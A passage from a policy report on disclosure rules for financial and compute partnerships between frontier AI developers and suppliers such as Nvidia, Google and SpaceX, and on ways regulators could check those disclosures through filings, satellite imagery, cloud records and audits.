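5. *Announcements.* Companies that announce a non-binding deal must say that it is not binding, and must report it if they later replace or abandon it.

Six kinds of deal test the wording:

| Case | Does the sample rule apply? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI's letter of intent | Only the clause on announcements | Yes, but no further |
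| Nvidia's licence and hiring deal with Groq | No | No, because merger law suits it better |
| Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI | Yes | Yes |
| A data centre held by a separate company | Yes, in OpenAI's case in Ohio | Yes |
| Compute rented through an intermediary | Yes for a large direct supplier, sometimes for companies behind it | Yes, for any company that can interrupt supply |
| Google's own lab and cloud | No, because there is no second company | A different report would be better |

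### A letter of intent

In September 2025 Nvidia (2025) and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a statement of plans they hoped to turn into a contract. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. More than two months later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the companies had not completed a definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). A $30 billion investment replaced the plan, and OpenAI has since received the money, according to finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Took a $30 Billion Investment From Nvidia* (2026).

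The sample rule would not have required a full report in September 2025, because neither company had committed itself. The announcement already called the deal a letter of intent, so it would have met the first half of the fifth clause. The second half would have required the companies to report that a smaller investment had replaced the plan. Instead, the public had to work this out from a conference talk, remarks to journalists and press reports. The investment that followed is reportable because of its size in dollars, although at about 3.6% it is too small to meet the ownership trigger.

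Requiring full reports on every letter of intent would fill the register with deals that never happened. It might also encourage companies to avoid putting early plans in writing.

### Licences, hiring and non-voting shares

In December 2025 Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology for running AI models, and Groq's founder, president and other staff joined Nvidia. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price, about 85%, as *goodwill*, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it has acquired a business, so Nvidia's accounts support the senators' view that this was more than a licence.

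The rest of Groq still sells cloud services, and in August 2026 it announced a $350 million funding round in which Nvidia planned to take part, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. The Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid merger review. Two people with knowledge of the inquiry said it might end in a fine but probably wouldn't undo the deal. The investigation began soon after the deal and was still open in September 2026, which suggests that rules based on companies' motives, such as the fourth clause of the sample rule, can be slow to enforce.

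The sample rule does not cover the Groq deal, because neither Nvidia nor Groq is a frontier developer of the kind it is meant for. Nvidia does train its own open models, such as Nemotron, and if one of those models passed the law's training threshold, Nvidia would have to report its partnerships. The main concern about the Groq deal is competition between chip makers, and merger authorities can demand far more evidence about that than a disclosure form would contain. If Nvidia made the same deal with Larch, the money trigger would apply, as it should. Nvidia would have to help with the report, since the people at Larch who understood the deal might now work for Nvidia.

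In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The shares reportedly carry no votes, so a trigger based on votes would count Meta's stake as zero, while the sample rule counts it as 49%. To cover this deal, the ownership clause has to apply when a frontier developer invests in a supplier as well as when a supplier invests in a developer.

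After Meta invested in Scale AI, Google, Scale AI's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they saw the company as effectively part of a competitor, according to the letter from Warren and her colleagues. Within weeks Scale AI had cut 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors, and in December 2025 it was still dealing with pay cuts and lost customers. The customers could react because Meta's investment was already public, but they didn't know whether Meta could see their data, so they had to choose between trusting Scale AI and leaving. A report would have helped them more if it had disclosed whether Meta had that access as well as the investment itself.

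### Financing companies and intermediaries

OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio involves at least three companies. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, is developing the site, and an OpenAI affiliate will rent it. OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating, so lenders were to price the debt against Nvidia's rating instead, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the affiliate's lease and power payments. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, as Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly report.

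An ownership trigger would not cover this arrangement. A trigger based on current compute would not cover it either, because Nvidia expects construction of the first phase to finish only in its 2029 financial year. Nor would a trigger based on past payments, because Nvidia has paid nothing under the guarantee. The sample rule covers the arrangement because the rule counts the maximum Nvidia could owe, and because Nvidia has exclusivity. Reporting it would be useful because the guarantee limits which chips OpenAI can use on a site with 20-year leases. The public knows about the guarantee only because Nvidia is a listed company.

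Nvidia's filing gives less detail about other data centres. Nvidia has $3.3 billion invested in "infrastructure financiers", companies that help pay for data centres, but the filing doesn't name them. Nvidia keeps these companies out of its consolidated accounts because it doesn't control them. A developer could rent a building without knowing that its chip supplier owned part of the landlord. Under the sample rule, the landlord would have to supply that information for the developer's report if the stake or any linked agreements met a trigger.

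Intermediaries can financially link companies that have no contract with each other. Nvidia has promised to spend $36 billion renting capacity from specialised AI clouds that buy its systems. The clouds can rent this capacity to other customers instead, which reduces what Nvidia owes, and in some cases Nvidia gets a share of the revenue. If Larch rents from one of these clouds, some of its money may therefore go to Nvidia.

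Larch should report the cloud if it supplies 20% of Larch's compute. The case for naming Nvidia too is weaker. Nvidia's promise makes the cloud's finances safer, but the cloud decides who gets the servers. The indirect-deals clause would cover Nvidia only if the money connected to Larch's servers reached $500 million or Nvidia had one of the listed rights. If the cloud itself rented the servers from Northcloud, and Northcloud could take them back with 90 days' notice, Larch should report Northcloud however small the payments were. Larch might not know about this right, so the cloud would have to tell it.

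### A lab and a cloud in one company

Google has to report its partnership with Anthropic under the sample rule, but its own AI lab has no contract with its cloud business to report. Treating the lab and the cloud business as partners would be artificial, because Google would be paying itself at prices it set.

If Northcloud owned 49% of Larch, it would have to help report what it supplied and on what terms. If the rule left out a developer's relationship with its sole owner altogether, Northcloud could stop reporting once it bought the rest of Larch, even though its power over Larch had grown. Merger authorities would probably review the purchase, but only once.

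AI developers that rent compute from a competitor such as Google also have reason to want information. One cloud provider in the FTC's study noted that its AI partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the provider. At least one provider compared how often customers used its own models and other developers' models, and based business decisions on the results. A company like Google could make a separate statement covering how much compute goes to its own lab, who allocates it when there isn't enough for everyone, and whether the lab's staff can see data about outside developers. The compute figure would be the most commercially sensitive, so the company could give it to the regulator in confidence.

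### Names, key terms or whole contracts

A list of partners' names is easy to produce but shows very little. An entry naming Nvidia as OpenAI's partner would not have changed during 2026, even though Nvidia went from a possible investor to a shareholder and then to the guarantor of OpenAI's largest planned site.

Full contracts include the prices and security details that are riskiest to publish. They are also long, and a reader may need side letters and earlier versions to understand them. The regulator should be able to ask for contracts, but it doesn't need to collect them all.

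Key terms are the best default. Nvidia described its Ohio guarantee in one paragraph that gives the cap, the capacity, the length of the leases, the exclusivity and the main ways the guarantee can end. The same paragraph shows where summaries fail. It refers to "certain tenant defaults", "limited exceptions" to exclusivity and a "satisfactory" credit rating without explaining any of them. A standard form could prevent this by asking specific questions:

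- What does each company give, and what does it receive?
- What are the minimum and maximum amounts, and when do they fall due?
- Which of the listed rights does the partner have, and what are the exceptions?
- How can each company leave, and with how much notice?
- How long would the developer need to move its main models to another supplier's chips?

The last question covers technical dependence, which a list of rights misses. The answer would be an estimate, and a developer negotiating with its supplier would want to keep it confidential.

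### When to report

The Wall Street Journal reported in late July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion in the Ohio deal, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. By August 14 the proposal was below $120 billion, a drop the newspaper attributed to investors' concerns about Nvidia's risk. The companies signed at $105 billion later that month, and Nvidia published the terms on August 26. A rule that required reports during negotiations would have put on record a figure more than twice the final one.

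Waiting for a signature also means that investors may learn of a deal too late to change it. In this case, they seem to have influenced the guarantee only because someone leaked the proposal. After the signing, they could have complained or sold their shares, but Nvidia would already have owed the money. Even so, signing is the better starting point, because a duty to publish negotiations would let competitors interfere with deals and give companies a reason to avoid writing anything down.

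After the first report, companies should report changes to rights and amounts on different schedules. A new veto or exclusivity clause can affect a developer's decisions at once, so companies should report it within 30 days, or before the partner first uses it if that is sooner. Amounts change more often, and a quarterly update would be enough. Annual updates would be too slow. For example, Nvidia's guarantees, excluding those for OpenAI, grew in one quarter from $3.5 billion in its August report to about $13 billion in November. The November figure is the $118 billion total given in Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026), minus the $105 billion for OpenAI.

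A transfer should also require an update. Nvidia has signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. If Larch took one over, a report that still named Nvidia as the tenant would mislead readers, unless Nvidia remained liable for the rent.

### Contracts that cross borders

A data centre in one country can depend on partners from another. The developer of OpenAI's site in Ohio has a Japanese parent company, and Japan is funding the site's power supply under a trade deal, although the US government controls that supply. A rule that covered only domestic partners or contracts signed in the country would miss many important deals, and companies could avoid it by signing through a foreign affiliate. A disclosure rule should therefore apply to any frontier developer that does business in the country, wherever its partners and servers are.

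A company's "location" can mean several things. Nvidia attributes $27 billion of its $96.2 billion in sales from May to July 2026 to Taiwan because the direct customers have their headquarters there, but it warns that the final customer and the delivery address may be elsewhere. A partnership report should separately state the location of the partner's headquarters, its ultimate parent and the country where the servers are.

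An ordinary confidentiality clause shouldn't excuse a company from disclosure, because companies can write an exception for legally required disclosure, as OpenAI and AMD did. Foreign law, however, may forbid a company to disclose some terms. In that case, the developer could name the partner, the kind of information it is withholding and the law that forbids disclosure. The regulator could then ask the other government for permission, or at least notice if developers kept citing the same country's law.

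Several governments may want the same facts. If New York, California and the EU each wrote their own form, a developer would have to explain the same contract three times, and small differences in definitions would make the answers hard to compare. One government could accept a report written for another and ask only for what was missing. The definitions matter more than the forms, because a stake like Amazon's in Anthropic would be large under a law that measured stakes by value but zero under one that measured them by votes.

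## How disclosures can be checked

Suppose Larch tells a regulator that Northcloud supplies 18% of its compute, just under the sample rule's 20% threshold, when the true figure is 22.5%. Larch may have made a mistake, picked a convenient way of counting or lied. The easiest way for the regulator to check is to ask Northcloud for its own figures and compare them with Larch's. Outsiders can already make similar comparisons when both partners publish securities filings.

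### Two companies' accounts of one contract

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It gave no price or end date. SpaceX gave both in its prospectus two weeks later. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. But Anthropic's prospectus in October put the total at up to $120.5 billion, and the monthly fee at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

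Neither company had made a mistake. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two sets of filings and found that the contract had grown. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October, and the monthly payment at full capacity rose to about two and a half times the original one. At the old rate, 36 months would have cost:

36 × $1.25 billion = $45 billion

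Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) had the right total as of May, but its headline implied that Anthropic would pay the full amount, which was a maximum. SpaceX's final prospectus in June stated that either company could give notice to end the deal after the first three months. If Anthropic had done so as early as possible, it would have paid for about six months, or no more than $7.5 billion.

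That also explains most of another apparent contradiction. In late May Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had leased out Colossus for only 180 days. The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* pointed out that this term did not appear in SpaceX's filing. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk seems to have given the contract's minimum length, while the filing gave its maximum.

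The new end date is harder to work out, because Anthropic wrote only that the terms extend "into 2029". Suppose they still end in May. Anthropic would pay the full rate for the 30 months from December 2026. Even if it had also paid the full rate for the seven months before that, the total would be:

37 × $3.1 billion = $114.7 billion

This is $5.8 billion less than the stated maximum. Either the agreements now run later into 2029 or the maximum includes some slack, and the filings fit both explanations.

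### An unnamed customer

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since June. In its report for the third quarter of 2026 it attributed 34.5% of its revenue to "Customer B", which pays its AI division. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic through an unnamed source, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026). Anyone can test that claim using the $14.58 billion of revenue in Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026):

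34.5% × $14.58 billion ≈ $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month

The monthly amount lies between the old rate and the new one, as expected while SpaceX is still delivering capacity. Google also rents from SpaceX, but its reported $920 million a month would come to only $2.76 billion a quarter. Anthropic disclosed that it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter, without naming the seller. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted the match but did not treat it as proof, since neither company links the two figures. Anthropic is almost certainly Customer B, but identifying it took a leak and both companies' filings, when SpaceX could have named the customer.

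Comparing filings can't show what companies intend to do. In November, a summary of an analysts' meeting circulated on X with a claim that Anthropic would not keep the SpaceX contract beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it, and Anthropic left the terms unchanged in its amendment of November 10, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The filings confirm only that Anthropic could leave by then.

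### The $200 billion Google report

The Information's report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google's cloud relied on one person with knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not verify the report, Anthropic declined to comment, and Google referred questions to Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Anthropic commits to spending US$200 billion on Google's cloud and chips*. Anthropic's October prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion.

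The gap is wider than it looks, because the reported deal lasts five years and the filed minimum covers more than seven:

- Reported: $200 billion ÷ 5 years = $40 billion a year
- Filed: $114.5 billion ÷ 7.25 years ≈ $15.8 billion a year

The source may have given Anthropic's expected spending, while the filing gave the least it must pay. Or the report may have covered more than one agreement. Anthropic expects to pay Google and others $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPU capacity, which would bring the total to between $239.5 billion and $264.5 billion, so the $200 billion could include part of that second deal. The source could also have been wrong.

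The Information also reported that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog. This doesn't independently support the $200 billion figure, because the share could have been calculated from it. $200 billion is 43% of the backlog of just over $460 billion, while the filed minimum would be about 25%. Google doesn't publish Anthropic's share, so outsiders can't tell which percentage is closer to the true one. A regulator with access to both companies' contracts could find out quickly.

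| Figures that differ | Likely explanation | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX: $1.25 billion a month in May, $3.1 billion in October | The companies enlarged the deal | Yes |
| SpaceX: 180 days or three years | Minimum and maximum length | Mostly, since Musk's wording was loose |
| SpaceX: May 2029 or "into 2029" | A later end date, or slack in the maximum | No |
| Google: a minimum of $114.5 billion in October, $121.3 billion in November | Anthropic updated the figure | Yes, but not why it rose |
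| Google: $200 billion reported, $114.5 billion filed | A forecast, a second agreement or an error | No |

Sometimes the two partners' disclosures agree. Amazon's quarterly report lists $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes and two share purchases of $5 billion each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The total of $18 billion matches Anthropic's figure. A match is good evidence for an amount that both companies had to record, but weak evidence that the disclosures are complete, because both partners may want to keep the same thing private.

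### Satellite images and permits

Physical evidence can show whether the data centres described in a filing get built, which even an accurate filing can't guarantee. Of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed on November 2, about $213.8 billion came from agreements that were cancellable or depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding money or a site. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda will end if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building.

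Epoch AI estimates a data centre's capacity by combining satellite images with permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Much of that equipment is on roofs or beside the buildings, where researchers can count and measure it. They can make a second estimate from permits for backup generators and power connections.

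Suppose Larch's data centre has 100 cooling units in use, each able to remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling:

- 100 × 1.5 megawatts = 150 megawatts
- 150 megawatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts = 100,000 chips

Cooling units that look alike from above can differ in capacity. If each unit could cool anywhere from 1 to 2 megawatts, the site could hold between about 67,000 and 133,000 chips. Spare units and half-empty buildings would add to the uncertainty. Images from several dates help because they show when a company finishes each building and installs its equipment.

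The same arithmetic can test a company's announcement. Anthropic said Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. An Nvidia H100 can draw 0.7 kilowatts by itself, and its server, network connections and cooling roughly double that. The two figures are therefore consistent, although a company could also invent figures that are consistent.

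Thermal images have also contradicted an official statement about this site. In 2025 its owner, then called xAI, applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines there, and Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were operating. The Southern Environmental Law Center published images from a flight over the site showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

However, none of these methods would have detected the main change at Colossus 1 in May 2026, when Anthropic took over the chips that SpaceX's own AI business had been using. The buildings, cooling units and power lines stayed the same. Colossus II is even harder to check, because SpaceX was training Grok 5 there while also renting capacity to Anthropic, and a photograph can't show how they divided the chips.

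Epoch AI's estimates suggest that finding out who uses a data centre can be harder than measuring its capacity. Its 90% range for SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 ran from 11% below its middle estimate to 13% above, while the range for Anthropic ran from 29% below to 45% above. SpaceXAI mostly used a few large sites of its own, whereas Anthropic rented from several companies that did not publish how much compute it had.

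### What cloud providers know about their tenants

A cloud provider knows which account rents each server. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that governments should require providers to identify their largest AI customers, much as banks must identify people who open accounts. The Commerce Department published a narrower plan in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report foreign customers that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The plan was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirement.

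Even if the plan had taken effect, it would have revealed little about these partnerships. A provider would have had to confirm that Anthropic or OpenAI was American, but not report what the company rented. A rule for partnerships would need to require records of the chips and hours a customer rents, whatever its nationality.

Providers already keep such records for billing. They may also be able to tell training from everyday use without reading any data. A large training run usually keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, while demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day. These patterns are only clues, since a developer can run several kinds of work on the same servers.

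Northcloud's records could help test Larch's claim of 18%, but not alone. Suppose Larch reports that it uses 100,000 equally powerful chips, of which 18,000 come from Northcloud. Northcloud confirms the 18,000. The regulator then asks Larch's other suppliers, whose records add up to only 62,000:

18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 62,000) = 22.5%

Larch had overstated its total to keep Northcloud below the threshold. To find this, the regulator needed records from every supplier, including any Larch had not mentioned.

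Resale makes the records less reliable. If Northcloud rents servers to Eastcloud, which rents them to Larch, Northcloud may never learn that Larch exists. The regulator might also count the same chips twice if both providers report them. To address this, the Commerce Department proposed requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers as well. Each company in the chain would have to pass the information on, and a false answer from any of them could leave the end user unidentified.

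Privacy also limits what can be checked. Customers encrypt data and expect their provider not to inspect it, and a hospital's records should not become visible because the hospital shares a data centre with an AI developer. These partnerships also raise a particular competition problem, because a law that made Google monitor Anthropic's work more closely would give Google more information about a competitor. Providers should therefore report only totals, such as chip-hours per customer, and send them to the regulator without giving their own AI staff access.

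### Questions from the authorities

An authority with legal powers can obtain evidence that satellite images and bills don't show, including side letters and managers' emails, but the process is slow. The FTC sent its orders to the five companies on January 25, 2024, and its staff published their study almost a year later, on January 17, 2025. Four days later, Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, so one of the most important terms in the study was already out of date. The study was still valuable as a description of how the partnerships worked.

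The SEC works faster because companies must satisfy its staff before they can sell shares. According to The National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*, the staff sent SpaceX 56 comments in their first letter, compared with an average of 22 in a Deloitte survey, and completed four rounds of review before SpaceX went public. The staff also asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic.

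SpaceX replied on June 1 that it did not have to publish the agreements. It argued that they were ordinary business and that it did not depend substantially on them, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The agreements stayed unpublished. By the third quarter, Customer B was providing more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, and the earliest date for giving notice had moved into 2027. The argument that SpaceX could easily find another renter may still hold while chips are scarce, but the argument about the notice period has become weaker.

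As this exchange shows, SEC staff can ask a good question and get a reasoned answer without testing whether the answer will remain true. Investors couldn't read the letters until July 13, a month after SpaceX's shares began trading. The SEC also doesn't vouch for a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

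### Financial and safety audits

Financial auditors test figures by reading contracts, checking samples of transactions and asking banks, customers and suppliers to confirm what they owe or hold. But their opinion covers the annual accounts, not a company's description of its business or risks, and half-year and quarterly figures normally get a lighter review. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors. Misstating a $20 billion payment would matter a great deal, but Northcloud's right to delay Larch's next model might have no value in the accounts.

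Auditors can't remove honest disagreement about what an investment is worth. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Both companies had to rely on estimates because Anthropic's shares did not yet have a market price, and careful auditors could have accepted both valuations.

Safety audits could reveal more about a partner's influence. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The duty falls on the developer, so an auditor would probably examine a cloud provider only as part of checking the developer's own safety framework. If Larch's framework limits access to its model weights to 50 people, the auditor would have to find out how many people at Northcloud could copy the weights. Larch might have no right to see Northcloud's access logs unless it had negotiated one.

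Large cloud providers already pay auditors to test their security, and they share the reports with customers. A safety auditor could use these reports to check a data centre's physical protection and general controls on staff access. The reports would not show whether the cloud provider, Northcloud, had pressed the developer, Larch, to shorten its testing. To check that, the safety auditor would need to read the developer's correspondence with its partner about release dates, and the developer would have to commit in its framework to keeping those records.

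### Lessons from the UK's ownership register

The UK government began collecting disclosures about company ownership before it had the means to check them. Since 2016, UK companies have had to name anyone who owns or controls more than 25% of them. Companies House, the agency that runs the register, published the names online for free but had little power to question what companies sent in.

Researchers soon found that people had written "British" in more than 500 ways, because the form accepted any text. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness reported that about 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. Many of these entries were probably typing errors, but deliberate lies were just as easy to file. The businessman Kevin Brewer had shown this in 2013 by registering a company in the name of Vince Cable, the minister responsible for Companies House.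 In 2018 Brewer became the first person in the UK convicted of filing false company information.

A 2023 law has allowed the agency to question and reject suspicious information since March 2024. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had about a year to do so. These identity checks, introduced nine years after the register, should stop people from registering babies and ministers, but they show only that an owner exists. Someone with a genuine passport can still pose as the owner of someone else's shares.

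A register of AI partnerships would be much smaller than the British one and would cover well-known companies such as Amazon and Anthropic, so its errors would more likely concern amounts, dates and rights than whether a company exists. The British experience still suggests that fixed answer options and standard company identifiers would prevent many mistakes, and that the regulator needs power from the start to reject reports. Publishing the British register also helped, because outsiders found the worst errors.

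Britain also requires banks and some other businesses to report certain mismatches between the register and what they know about a customer's owners. A lender to Larch could similarly be required to tell the regulator if its loan documents showed that Northcloud had guaranteed Larch's debt but the register did not.

### Side agreements and conversations

A *side agreement* changes a contract without appearing in it. In the 1990s, staff at the software company Informix gave customers secret letters promising refunds and other concessions. The main contracts looked like completed sales, and Informix had to correct three years of accounts after the letters were discovered. Comparing the buyer's and seller's copies of the main contracts would not have revealed the letters, because the copies were identical. Auditors can ask customers whether a side agreement exists, but a customer that benefits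 from one has a reason to deny it.

AI partnerships have side letters too, though these can be legal. The British regulator learned of Google's consultation rights at Anthropic only because it was examining Amazon. A disclosure law could require executives to sign a statement that they had reported every such letter. That would make lying riskier, but to catch a false statement, a regulator would still need a leak, a lawsuit or a question that happened to expose it.

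Informal influence is even harder to detect, because it may not break any rules. Satya Nadella's objections to possible OpenAI directors became public through a trial about something else. If Larch drops a product just to stay on good terms with Northcloud, both companies can still truthfully report that Northcloud has no power over what Larch sells.
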